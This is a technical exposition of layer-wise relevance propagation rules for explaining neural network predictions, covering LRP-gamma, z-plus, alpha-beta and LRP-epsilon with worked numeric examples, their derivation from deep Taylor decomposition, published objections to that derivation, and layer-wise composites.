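The z-plus rule never changes the sign of the relevance it propagates. If h_1 has relevance −1, LRP-0 sends −2 to x_1 and 1 to x_2, while z-plus sends −1 to x_1 and nothing to x_2. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) treats this as a strength. If the rule in the top layer has already separated evidence for the class from evidence against it, suppressing negative contributions in the lower layers preserves that separation down to the input.

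The z-plus rule passes on negative relevance only if it receives some. If the class score is positive and every layer uses z-plus, no relevance is negative, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class.

### Definition and limits of the gamma rule

Montavon and colleagues introduced LRP-gamma in 2019. Samek and colleagues, an overlapping group, explain the rule's purpose in terms of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Stacking many of these layers makes a network strongly nonlinear, so it is hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the score. They consider it more practical to give relevance to a group of pixels for their combined effect, and favouring positive contributions encourages this. If neighbouring pixels have large contributions of opposite sign, LRP-0 scatters large positive and negative values across them.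 Reducing the negative values leaves a smoother patch with the same total.

Like LRP-gamma, the alpha-beta rule favours positive contributions. Samek and colleagues write that LRP-gamma can be justified as a Taylor expansion around a root point fairly close to the actual activations.

The rule replaces every weight w_jk by w_jk + γ w_jk^+, where w_jk^+ is the weight itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. Positive weights thus grow by a factor of 1 + γ and negative weights stay as they are:

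R_j←k = a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk^+) / z_k(γ) · R_k

z_k(γ) = Σ_j a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk^+)

The bias is again one of the terms in the sum, and a positive bias also grows by 1 + γ. Because activations after a ReLU are never negative, a positive weight always gives a contribution that is positive or zero. The denominator is therefore

z_k(γ) = (1 + γ) P_k − N_k = z_k + γ P_k

Conservation holds for every γ because the denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the shares, including that of the bias, add up to 1. Without biases, the inputs receive the whole score.

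The gamma rule is LRP-0 at γ = 0, where the weights do not change, and approaches z-plus as γ grows. For large γ, the share of a positive contribution, (1 + γ) z_jk / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k), approaches z_jk / P_k because N_k becomes negligible relative to (1 + γ) P_k. The share of a negative contribution approaches zero because its numerator is fixed while the same denominator grows.

For intermediate values, one can write the rule as a mixture of those limits. Splitting the numerator into z_jk and the extra weight on the positive part gives

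LRP-gamma message = (1 − λ_k) × LRP-0 message + λ_k × z-plus message

λ_k = γ P_k / (z_k + γ P_k)

For the example neuron with γ = 0.25, λ_k is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. The first input receives 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 0.6 ≈ 1.67. The mixing weight λ_k differs between neurons even though γ is the same for all of them.

These formulas assume a positive pre-activation. A hidden neuron that holds relevance always has one, but the output neuron has no ReLU, so its score can be negative. If P_k = 4 and N_k = 5, for example, a γ of 0.25 makes the denominator zero.

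The following table gives the messages of the example neuron when it has a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Contribution 3 | Contribution 2 | Contribution −4 | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (γ = 0) | 3 | 2 | −4 | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 | −1.78 | 2.78 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| z-plus (γ → ∞) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 2 |

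All five rules divide the positive total in the ratio 3 to 2, but they differ in the balance between positive and negative messages. At γ = 0.25, which *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* calls the commonly used value, the input with the negative contribution still gets the message of largest magnitude. This is no longer true once γ exceeds 1/3, because 3 (1 + γ) is then larger than 4.

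Raising γ also reduces the messages to the positive inputs, although the rule is supposed to favour them. Their total falls from 5 to 2.78, 1.67 and finally 1. The reason is conservation. The positive messages have to add up to the neuron's relevance plus whatever is needed to offset the negative messages. As the negative messages shrink, there is less to offset. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, proved this for any active neuron by differentiating the shares. The derivative of a positive share with respect to γ is

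−z_jk N_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k)²

which is negative whenever the neuron has any negative contribution. "Favouring" is therefore a statement about proportions. The positive inputs get a larger part of the relevance in circulation, but there is less of it.

### A separate beta for each neuron

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* places LRP-gamma conceptually between the symmetric rules and the asymmetric alpha-beta rule. The algebra gives a more exact relationship. Adding up the LRP-gamma messages of each sign and dividing by R_k gives the totals

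α_k = (1 + γ) P_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k)

β_k = N_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k)

for the positive contributors and (with a minus sign) the negative ones. Their difference is 1. Within each sign, the inputs share the total in proportion to their contributions, as the alpha-beta rule requires. So LRP-gamma is an alpha-beta rule, except that every neuron has its own β, which depends on how its evidence happens to be balanced for this particular input.

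LRP-0 belongs to the same family, with β_k = N_k / z_k. It produces large shares at neurons where this ratio is large. The next table compares β_k for different balances of evidence, from almost entirely positive to almost evenly split.

| N_k / P_k | LRP-0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
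| 0.8 | 4 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.81 | 0.98 | 1 |

In the upper rows, where the evidence is one-sided, LRP-gamma sends hardly any negative relevance and differs little from LRP-0 because there is little cancellation to remove. Maeß and colleagues likewise observe that γ has no significant effect on their measure of stability for a layer if positive contributions already dominate in every neuron. If a neuron has no negative contributions, β_k is zero and α_k is 1, so the doubling that occurred at h_2 under the alpha-beta rule cannot happen.

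γ has a large effect when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In the bottom row, LRP-0 assigns a total of 100 times the neuron's relevance to the inputs with positive contributions and −99 times to those with negative ones. A γ of 0.25 reduces the magnitudes of these totals to 4.81 and 3.81. For any active neuron, β_k stays below 1/γ, which also limits how fast relevance can grow from layer to layer.

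The fixed rule with α = 2 and β = 1 reduces negative relevance compared with LRP-0 only where N_k is more than half of P_k. Where N_k is less than half of P_k, the rule increases negative relevance, by a factor of nine in the row for 0.1. A heatmap from this rule can therefore contain a lot of negative relevance from neurons that had almost no negative evidence. LRP-gamma can reproduce the rule at a neuron where N_k is at least half of P_k, with γ = 2 N_k / P_k − 1. This gives γ = 0.6 for the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4, but a neuron with a different ratio of N_k to P_k would need a different γ.

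The two rules differ in how much a unit of positive contribution counts relative to a unit of negative contribution at the same neuron. Under LRP-gamma, this ratio is always 1 + γ. Under the alpha-beta rule, it is α N_k / (β P_k), which varies between neurons because the rule fixes the total that each sign receives. For α = 2 and β = 1, the ratio is 1.6 at the example neuron. At the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −0.05, it is 0.02, so each negative unit counts 50 times as much as a positive one.

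LRP-gamma seems easier to defend than the alpha-beta rule because it keeps small contributions small, but it doesn't guarantee less negative relevance. At the common value of γ = 0.25, it gives the negative input of the example neuron a relevance of −1.78, while the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 gives it −1. Setting β = 1 also puts a tighter limit on negative relevance at every neuron than γ = 0.25 does.

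### Input times a modified gradient

The proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input wrote the relevance of a neuron as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k c_k. The same substitution works for LRP-gamma:

c_j = Σ_(k active) (w_jk + γ w_jk^+) · (a_k / z_k(γ)) · c_k

At the output neuron, where there is no ReLU, the score replaces a_k and c_k is 1. In the lowest layer, R_i = x_i c_i. The explanation is still the input times a factor that a backward pass can compute, but this factor is no longer the derivative of the output.

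It differs from ordinary backpropagation in two ways. Positive weights are larger by 1 + γ, and every active neuron multiplies what it passes on by the rescaling factor

a_k / z_k(γ) = (P_k − N_k) / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k)

This factor is 1 at γ = 0. For γ > 0 it is at most 1/(1 + γ), which it reaches only when the neuron has no negative contributions. The factor then exactly cancels the increase in the positive weights, and the neuron passes relevance down as ordinary backpropagation would.

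At every other neuron, the factor more than undoes them. With N_k / P_k = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the factor is 0.44, so a positive weight is effectively multiplied by 1.25 × 0.44 = 0.56 and a negative weight by 0.44. Compared with the gradient, LRP-gamma therefore amplifies no paths and weakens those through neurons with conflicting evidence, reducing negative connections more than positive ones.

LRP-epsilon has a similar factor, z_k / (z_k + ε). Since z_k(γ) equals z_k + γ P_k, LRP-gamma uses the same formula with γ P_k in place of ε as the stabiliser. This stabiliser grows with the neuron's contributions, so the effect of a given γ does not depend on the scale of the layer, whereas the effect of a given ε does.

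LRP-epsilon drops the relevance that the stabiliser removes, while LRP-gamma returns it to the positive contributors through the z-plus part of the mixture above.

The small network near its threshold shows both effects. LRP-0 gave relevances of (0, 2) at x = (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) at x = (0.99, 1). LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25 gives (0.97, 1.03) and (0.99, 1) at the same points. At the first point, h_1 has contributions of 1.01 and −1, so its rescaling factor is 0.04 and it moves very little relevance between the inputs. The jump almost vanishes, as it did under LRP-epsilon, but the relevances still add up to the score.

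LRP uses the larger weights only when it propagates relevance backward. The activations a_j and the set of active neurons come from the ordinary forward pass with the original weights, so the network whose prediction LRP explains is unchanged.

That separation makes the rule easy to program. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a programming guide that he updated in 2019, covers LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma with one procedure, in which a function ρ changes the weights and biases. For each layer it computes

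z_k = ε + Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk)

s_k = R_k / z_k

c_j = Σ_k ρ(w_jk) s_k

R_j = a_j c_j

In the example neuron, all activations are 1 and the weights are 3, 2 and −4. With γ = 1 and ε = 0, ρ changes the weights to 6, 4 and −4. Their sum z_k is 6, so s_k is 1/6 for a relevance of 1. Multiplying the new weights by 1/6 gives the messages in the table: 1, 0.67 and −0.67.

Writing out these sums for a convolutional layer would be tedious. Montavon instead runs a copy of the layer with the changed weights to get z_k. He then uses automatic differentiation to get c_j, the derivative of Σ_k z_k s_k with respect to the activations, treating s_k as a constant. The same few lines of code work for fully connected, convolutional and average pooling layers.

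### The small network at different values of gamma

Applying LRP-gamma in both layers of the small network, including the output neuron, changes which input appears more important. The table is for x = (2, 1) and the output y = h_2 − h_1 = 2.

| γ | h_1 | h_2 | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.73 | 2.73 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 2.40 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ∞ | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

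In every row, the relevances in each layer sum to the output score of 2. For γ = 0.25, the contributions to y are 3 from h_2 and −1 from h_1, and the rule raises the 3 to 3.75. The contributions now sum to 2.75, so h_2 receives 2 × 3.75/2.75 = 2.73 and h_1 receives −0.73. Neuron h_2 has only positive contributions, in the ratio 2 to 1, so its relevance splits into 1.82 and 0.91. Neuron h_1 has contributions of 2 and −1, which become 2.5 and −1, so it passes −1.21 to x_1 and 0.48 to x_2.

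The ranking reverses because x_1 raises both h_2, which raises y, and h_1, which lowers y. Under LRP-0, x_1 receives relevance of 2 through h_2 and −2 through h_1, and these cancel. As γ grows, the relevance through h_1 weakens from −2 to −1.21, then −0.53 and finally 0, while the relevance through h_2 only falls from 2 to 1.33. x_2 raises y through both hidden units, because it lowers h_1, but a larger γ removes most of the relevance it receives for lowering h_1. The two inputs receive equal relevance at a γ of about 0.78.

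The z-plus rule assigns x_1 positive relevance for activating h_2 but no negative relevance for activating h_1. This omission is substantial here, because a small change in x_1 would not change y.

Occluding x_1 lowered the output by 1, and occluding x_2 lowered it by 2. The Shapley values were 0.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2. Both methods rank x_2 first, as does LRP-gamma for γ below 0.78. LRP-gamma matches the Shapley values exactly at a γ of about 0.18.

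Adopting γ = 0.18 on these grounds would be a mistake. At x = (1, 2), neuron h_1 is inactive and h_2 has only positive contributions, so the explanation is (1, 2) for every γ. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5, which no γ can reproduce. A network with two inputs can show how γ changes a ranking, but it is not a basis for choosing a value. Even the explanation's agreement with an outside standard depends on the input.

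Omitting negative evidence also matters more for some questions than for others. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* considers networks that predict weather and climate quantities, which often reflect a balance between opposing processes such as forcing and dissipation. It warns that amplifying positive contributions can distort this balance. Suppose the contributions of 3 and 2 in the example neuron stood for forcing and the −4 for dissipation. Forcing is then 1.25 times as strong as dissipation, but with γ = 1 it receives 2.5 times as much relevance. According to the paper, such a rule may suit someone who wants to know which inputs drive a heatwave or heavy rainfall.

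## Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions, and the objections

In the small network, no single value of γ reproduced the Shapley values at every input, so LRP-gamma needs another justification. Its proponents derive it, along with LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon, from deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). Montavon, Bach and colleagues developed this framework in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) because the choice among LRP rules had been mostly heuristic. The chapter that introduced LRP-gamma, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), presents DTD as the theoretical justification for the whole procedure. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still describes it as the common way to formulate the rules.

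A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one that matches it at a reference point x̃:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) + remainder

The sum has one term for each feature. If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, and the remainder is small, these terms add up to roughly f(x). Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, so that the class score vanishes but the trees and the sky stay unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, so the explanation assigns relevance only to the building.

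Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. Finding the nearest root is an optimisation problem that may be intractable, and the result may differ imperceptibly from the original image. The gradient at the root is also subject to shattering. Montavon and colleagues found that expanding at the nearest root lost a large part of the score even in a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit.

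DTD therefore makes a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron. It treats the relevance R_k that the neuron has already received as a function of the activations in the layer below, and expands that function at a root point. The first-order terms are the messages R_j←k. Each neuron can have its own root point, as the notation in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) makes explicit.

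### The relevance model

The true dependence of R_k on the lower activations is complicated, because it includes the forward pass from there to the output and the backward pass down again. DTD replaces it with a simple model:

R_k(a) = c_k · ReLU(Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

The factor c_k is the one from the earlier proofs, where R_k = a_k c_k. The new assumption is that c_k stays constant when the activations change. The model is then a rescaled ReLU neuron. It is linear wherever the neuron is active, so the expansion has no remainder there, and its first-order terms are

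R_j←k = (a_j − ã_j) w_jk c_k

where ã is the root point.

The argument for treating c_k as constant starts at the output and moves down through the layers. The output neuron's relevance is its own score, so its factor is 1. If the model holds in one layer, then under each rule the relevance of a neuron in the layer below is its activation a_j times a new factor, which depends on the activations only through sums over whole layers. Samek and colleagues say that two nested sums dilute this dependence, and conclude that one can treat the new factor as constant too. Montavon and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument for the z-plus rule, saying that the corresponding terms depend only weakly on the activations.

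This is a plausibility argument, and it is convincing for a wide layer in which many neurons contribute similar amounts. It is weaker if a few neurons dominate, or if the positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because a small change in activation can then change the ratio a_k / z_k(γ) a lot. For LRP-0, c_k is the derivative of the output with respect to a_k, so it is exactly constant until some neuron above switches on or off, and then it jumps.

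The conditions also depend on the type of model. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) uses the same technique for classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. For these classifiers, the approximation is especially accurate when one pair of examples strongly dominates.

Montavon and colleagues also tried learning the relevance function from data instead of assuming its form. On the digit task, using a network with two hidden layers, the trained version and the constant-factor version gave heatmaps of similar quality. This only weakly supports the constant-factor assumption, because the trained version also treats the influence of the higher layers as nearly independent of the activations below.

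### The root point of each rule

To find a root, one starts at the actual activations and moves along a direction v until the neuron reaches its threshold: ã = a − t v. For an active neuron, setting the pre-activation to zero gives

z_k − t Σ_j v_j w_jk = 0, so t = z_k / Σ_j v_j w_jk

Inserting this root into the first-order terms, and using R_k = z_k c_k, gives the messages

R_j←k = (v_j w_jk / Σ_i v_i w_ik) R_k

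The factor c_k cancels, so the direction alone determines how the neuron divides its relevance. The next derivations assume that the neuron has no bias.

For LRP-0, the direction is the activation vector a. The sum in the denominator is then z_k, so t = 1 and the root is the origin, where every input is zero. The messages are (z_jk / z_k) R_k, which is the LRP-0 rule.

LRP-epsilon uses the same direction but stops earlier, at the point δa with δ = ε / (z_k + ε). The first-order terms are (1 − δ) z_jk c_k, which equals z_jk R_k / (z_k + ε). The neuron still outputs δ z_k at this reference point, so the point is not a root and the expansion has a constant term, δ R_k. This term is the relevance that LRP-epsilon drops.

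LRP-gamma takes larger steps along the inputs with positive weights. The search line is

ã_j = a_j − t a_j (1 + γ) if w_jk is positive

ã_j = a_j − t a_j otherwise

The denominator Σ_j v_j w_jk is now (1 + γ) P_k − N_k, and inserting the direction into the message formula gives the LRP-gamma rule. The step length is

t = (P_k − N_k) / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k)

This is the rescaling factor by which LRP-gamma weakens the backward pass at a neuron with conflicting evidence. Inserting t into the two lines gives the root itself:

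ã_j = a_j · γ N_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k) if w_jk is positive

ã_j = a_j · γ P_k / ((1 + γ) P_k − N_k) otherwise

An active neuron has P_k > N_k, so the denominators are positive. The numerators are never negative, so the root has no negative components. This matters because ReLU activations can't be negative, so a reference point with negative components could never occur in the network. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so each component of the root also lies between zero and the actual activation.

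For the neuron with weights 3, 2 and −4 and activations of 1, γ = 1 gives a step length of 1/6. The two inputs with positive weights drop by 2/6, to 0.67, and the third drops by 1/6, to 0.83. At this reference point, the contributions are 2, 1.33 and −3.33, which add up to zero. The table below lists the reference points of the different rules, their distances from (1, 1, 1), and the messages when the neuron has a relevance of 1.

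| Rule | Reference point | Distance | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 | 3, 2, −4 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.39 | 2.4, 1.6, −3.2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.56) | 0.90 | 1.67, 1.11, −1.78 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.83) | 0.50 | 1, 0.67, −0.67 |
| z-plus (γ → ∞) | (0.8, 0.8, 1) | 0.28 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

Biases complicate the derivation because the search for a root changes the activations but cannot change a bias. A negative bias does little harm because the root still exists, although the inputs now share all the relevance and the bias keeps none. If the bias is positive, the neuron may be active even at the origin, and there may be no root on the way there. For the neuron with contributions of 2 and −1.99 and a bias of 1, the line through the origin reaches a root only at −100 times the actual activations, which is why leaving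 the bias out of the denominator led to messages of 202 and −200.99.

Montavon and colleagues therefore forbid positive biases in the networks they train themselves. For two existing image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they treat positive biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the root point and the treatment of the bias as the two core design choices in DTD.

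### Whether a closer root is better

Samek and colleagues use these distances to explain why some rules produce cleaner heatmaps. The root of LRP-0 is far from the data, so the expansion is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The reference points of LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma are closer and give the prediction a better context. As in the blurred building example, comparing the photograph with a black image involves every object in it, but a nearly identical image limits the comparison to what the class score depends on.

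In the table, moving to the origin sets the third input to zero, and because this input had been lowering the neuron's activation, it gets a relevance of −4. The z-plus root does not change the third input, so its relevance is zero.

None of these rules uses the closest root, which is reached by moving along the weight vector, with v_j = w_jk. For the example neuron, this root is (0.90, 0.93, 1.14), only 0.19 away. The messages are then proportional to the squared weights: 0.31, 0.14 and 0.55. The third input receives more than half of the relevance, with a positive sign, although it is the only input that lowered the neuron's pre-activation. This makes some sense, because a higher third input would have switched the neuron off, but people would hardly expect a heatmap to show it.

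Montavon and colleagues derive this squared-weight rule for inputs that can take any real value. For ReLU activations, they restrict the search to a segment that leads to the z-plus rule, because the nearest root may have negative components. In this example it has none, so requiring non-negative values does not exclude it. They prefer z-plus to the squared-weight rule here because they chose this segment. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) says that the segment "incidentally guarantees" both an admissible root and positive relevance.

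Distance can therefore explain the order of the rules in the table, but as a general criterion it would select a rule that none of its proponents recommends for hidden layers.

### Roots outside the linear region

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the explanations from several such rules do not depend on the parameters of later layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) then examined whether the theory's premises hold in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

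Their first objection is that Taylor's theorem requires the derivative to be continuous between the input and the root, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. The root must therefore lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the set of points reachable from the input without the gradient changing. Outside that region the gradient may be completely different, so nothing bounds the error of the expansion.

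Dividing the network into layers does not relax this requirement. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the admissible region for a root in any layer lies within the linear region of the part of the network above it. They regard the size of these linear regions as the more fundamental problem, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth and each may be tiny. This undermines one of the reasons for DTD, which was to avoid the difficulties of finding a root for the whole network.

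The rules don't guarantee that a root lies inside the region. Suppose that a second neuron in the same layer as the example neuron has weights of 1, 0 and −0.9. At (1, 1, 1) its pre-activation is 0.1, so it is active. At the first neuron's root for γ = 1, its pre-activation is 0.67 − 0.75 = −0.08, so it is inactive. If the second neuron affects the output, the network's gradient has changed.

To find out how often this happens, Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with ten neurons per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, calculated root points for four rules, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If every root were admissible, the two gradients would always match. For LRP-gamma with γ = 1, they matched for 38.7% of the roots. At 13.85% of the roots, the network had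 exactly the same output as at the input, so these points cannot explain the output. None of the other rules reached a 100% match either.

Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to lie in the same region, so the share of admissible roots could be lower than 38.7%. However, according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the step length is R_k / Σ_j v_j w_jk, whereas the derivation above has z_k in the numerator. The two differ by the factor c_k, so the test point lies c_k times as far away as the root. The messages are correct either way, which is why the implementation matched a standard software library. But many of the points tested are not roots, so the true percentage could be higher or lower than 38.7%.

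The same substitution explains a disagreement about negative roots. Sixt and Landgraf say in a footnote that LRP-gamma can lead to negative root points when the relevance is large, while Samek and colleagues say the root point's components are positive. The footnote again uses the relevance as the step length. If the step length is z_k instead, the root does not depend on the relevance, and the proof above applies to any neuron without a positive bias.

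The network was also untrained. Sixt and Landgraf consider this acceptable because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and the two-neuron example above also disproves the claim. The 38.7% figure is not an estimate for trained image classifiers, though Sixt and Landgraf expect the situation to be worse in deeper networks.

Another of Sixt and Landgraf's counterexamples is less damaging. Montavon and colleagues require non-positive biases so that the origin is a root. Sixt and Landgraf reply that with a bias of −1 the gradient at the origin is zero, so the origin lies in a different region from any active input. But the derivation uses the origin only to show that the segment from the origin to the input must cross the threshold. It expands the function at that crossing, using the derivative from the active side.

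### What a changing factor does to the messages

If a root lies outside the linear region, c_k at the root may differ from c_k at the input. Sixt and Landgraf point out that no global constant can exist, and that a local one is justified only inside the region. For LRP-gamma, c_k can vary even without any neuron switching. In the small network with γ = 1, the factor of h_1 is

c = −(h_2 − h_1) / (2 h_2 − h_1)

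At x = (2, 1) the factor is −0.4. The root point for h_1 is (0.67, 0.67), where h_1 = 0 and h_2 = 1.33, and the factor there is −0.5. At x = (2, 0.1), where h_1 and h_2 nearly cancel in the output, the change is much larger, from −0.087 at the input to −0.5 at the root. The factor treated as constant can therefore change almost sixfold, although this is close to a worst case because a layer of two neurons offers very little dilution.

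The damage is smaller than these numbers suggest. If c_k varies, the derivative of R_k = a_k c_k has two parts:

∂R_k/∂a_j = w_jk c_k + a_k · ∂c_k/∂a_j

At a root, a_k is zero, so the second part vanishes if c_k is smooth there. Each first-order term is then (a_j − ã_j) w_jk times the value of c_k at the root. A different c_k rescales all the messages from a neuron by the same factor.

At x = (2, 1), for example, a true Taylor expansion of the relevance of h_1 gives −0.67 to x_1 and 0.17 to x_2. These add up to −0.5, although h_1 has a relevance of only −0.4. LRP-gamma gives −0.53 to x_1 and 0.13 to x_2, which is the same ratio of about −4 to 1.

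Given the root, the expansion justifies how LRP-gamma splits a neuron's relevance, but not the total amount. The total comes from conservation, which follows in DTD from the assumption that the factor c_k is constant. If c_k has the opposite sign at the root, the true expansion would reverse the sign of every message. The argument also doesn't cover LRP-epsilon, because a_k is not zero at that rule's reference point.

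### Fixed roots and moving roots

In their remaining theorems, Sixt and Landgraf apply the Taylor expansion strictly, without assuming a constant c_k. A layer's relevance then depends on its activations and its root points, and the next expansion has to differentiate both.

Suppose first that the root points are locally constant, meaning that they stay where they are when the input changes slightly. Then only the ordinary derivatives of the network remain, and the chain rule multiplies them together. Up to a constant term, the relevance of input i is

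R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

With a root at zero, this is gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf note that using one root per linear region would be valid and even desirable, since the root would have to be found only once. But DTD was meant to be more stable than the gradient, and in this case it only reproduces the gradient.

A chain of two neurons illustrates the alternative. Let h = x and y = h for positive values. Expanding y at a reference point h̃ gives h a relevance of h − h̃. The next expansion differentiates this relevance with respect to x. If h̃ is fixed, the derivative is 1. If h̃ rises by 0.9 whenever h rises by 1, the derivative is 0.1, and if h̃ falls by 1, the derivative is 2. All three cases can have the same h̃ at the given input, so the explanation depends on how the reference point would move for other inputs, which the theory hardly restricts. With many neurons, one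 can adjust each derivative separately. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify any explanation and is therefore insufficient as a theory.

Smooth activation functions would allow roots anywhere, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer then adds a higher-order derivative. A network with n layers therefore involves derivatives of order n, whose behaviour is unclear.

The theorem about moving roots does not directly describe the rules used in practice, because LRP holds c_k fixed and never differentiates a root. But these rules allow much the same freedom. If no weight is zero, then for any shares s_j that add up to 1, the direction v_j = s_j / w_jk leads to a root whose messages are exactly s_j R_k. For the example neuron, the root (0.67, 1, 1) gives all the relevance to the first input, and the root (1, 1, 1.25) gives all of it to the third, which lowers the pre-activation. Both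 roots are non-negative, and the second is closer to the data than the z-plus root. The existence of a root point is therefore no evidence in favour of a rule.

Sixt and Landgraf add that, unlike the Shapley value, DTD has no set of axioms with a unique solution. They quote the 2019 chapter, which advises inspecting the properties of the layers and asking the human which explanation is most understandable. They take this advice as a sign that the choice of rule is up to the user.

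### What the derivation still supports

DTD has been productive as a way of designing rules. Samek and colleagues, writing before this critique, consider the link to Taylor expansions a strength of LRP because it turns the choice of rule into a choice of root point. One can then require the root to be a legitimate value for the layer, which is also how the special rules for pixels came about. *AttnLRP* (2024) presents its rules for transformers as an extension within the same framework.

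Deriving a rule from a Taylor expansion doesn't necessarily make it better. Montavon and colleagues found that deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across models and datasets, while the best parameters for the older LRP rules varied. For example, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet but produced overly sparse heatmaps for GoogLeNet. However, the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and assigned very little evidence to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the explanation for this advantage to future work.

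The root points support a more specific conclusion if every component of the reference point lies between zero and the actual activation, a condition that Taylor's theorem does not require. The reference is then a state in which some of the layer's activity has been removed and none has been added. Since a_j − ã_j is between 0 and a_j, every message (a_j − ã_j) w_jk c_k lies between zero and z_jk c_k, which is the message LRP-0 would send for the same relevance. Therefore, no input can receive relevance with the wrong sign for its contribution, or more relevance than under LRP-0.

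LRP-0, LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and z-plus all meet this requirement at neurons without a bias. The squared-weight rule fails at the example neuron because its root raises the third input above 1. Samek and colleagues list the alpha-beta rule as having no deep Taylor interpretation unless α = 1 and β = 0. However, with α = 2 and β = 1, it does have an acceptable root at the example neuron, (0.6, 0.6, 0.75). If the contributions are instead 3, 2 and −0.05, the root is at (−0.98, −0.98, −98), which is not acceptable. This happens at the one-sided neurons where the rule assigned a large negative relevance to a tiny contribution, so here the unacceptable root does correspond to a real defect.

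The requirement does not determine γ, because every value from zero to infinity gives a root between the origin and the actual activations. The derivation's only reason for choosing 0.25 over 1 is the doubtful appeal to distance. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* likewise leaves the position of the reference point on its segment to a parameter between 0 and 1. Maeß and colleagues analyse γ without using root points, and prove that an upper bound on how much the propagation can magnify relevance falls as γ grows.

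## Applying different rules at different depths of a network

The deep Taylor derivation and the conservation property both apply to each neuron separately, so different layers can use different rules. The network as a whole still conserves relevance as long as each rule does. Practitioners call such an assignment of rules to layers a composite. A common composite for image classifiers uses LRP-0 near the output, LRP-epsilon in the middle layers, LRP-gamma in the lower convolutional layers and a special rule at the pixels.

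### What each choice is meant to prevent

Samek and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the last few layers of a classifier. Few neurons lie between those layers and the output, so shattered gradients are not a problem there. LRP-0 also preserves negative evidence that LRP-gamma would weaken. In the small network at x = (2, 1), LRP-gamma with γ = 1 in both layers assigned relevances of 1.07 to x_1 and 0.93 to x_2. With LRP-0 at the output neuron instead, h_1 has a relevance of −1 and h_2 has 3. If the hidden neurons still use γ = 1, h_1 passes −1.33 to x_1 and 0.33 to x_2, while h_2 passes 2 to x_1 and 1 to x_2. The totals are 0.67 for x_1 and 1.33 for x_2. Under this composite, x_2 ranks first for every finite γ, whereas the ranking reversed at γ ≈ 0.78 when both layers used LRP-gamma.

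In the middle layers of the network, LRP-epsilon is meant to stop noise from building up by suppressing neurons whose contributions are weak or cancel out. Samek and colleagues have observed that it works well in fully connected layers and in the topmost convolutional layers. Using it in every layer would lose a lot of relevance, because the losses multiply with depth.

In the lower convolutional layers, the rule changes to LRP-gamma, which keeps neighbouring pixels from receiving large relevance values of opposite sign. LRP-gamma doesn't work at the input layer because it requires non-negative inputs, and pixel values can be negative.

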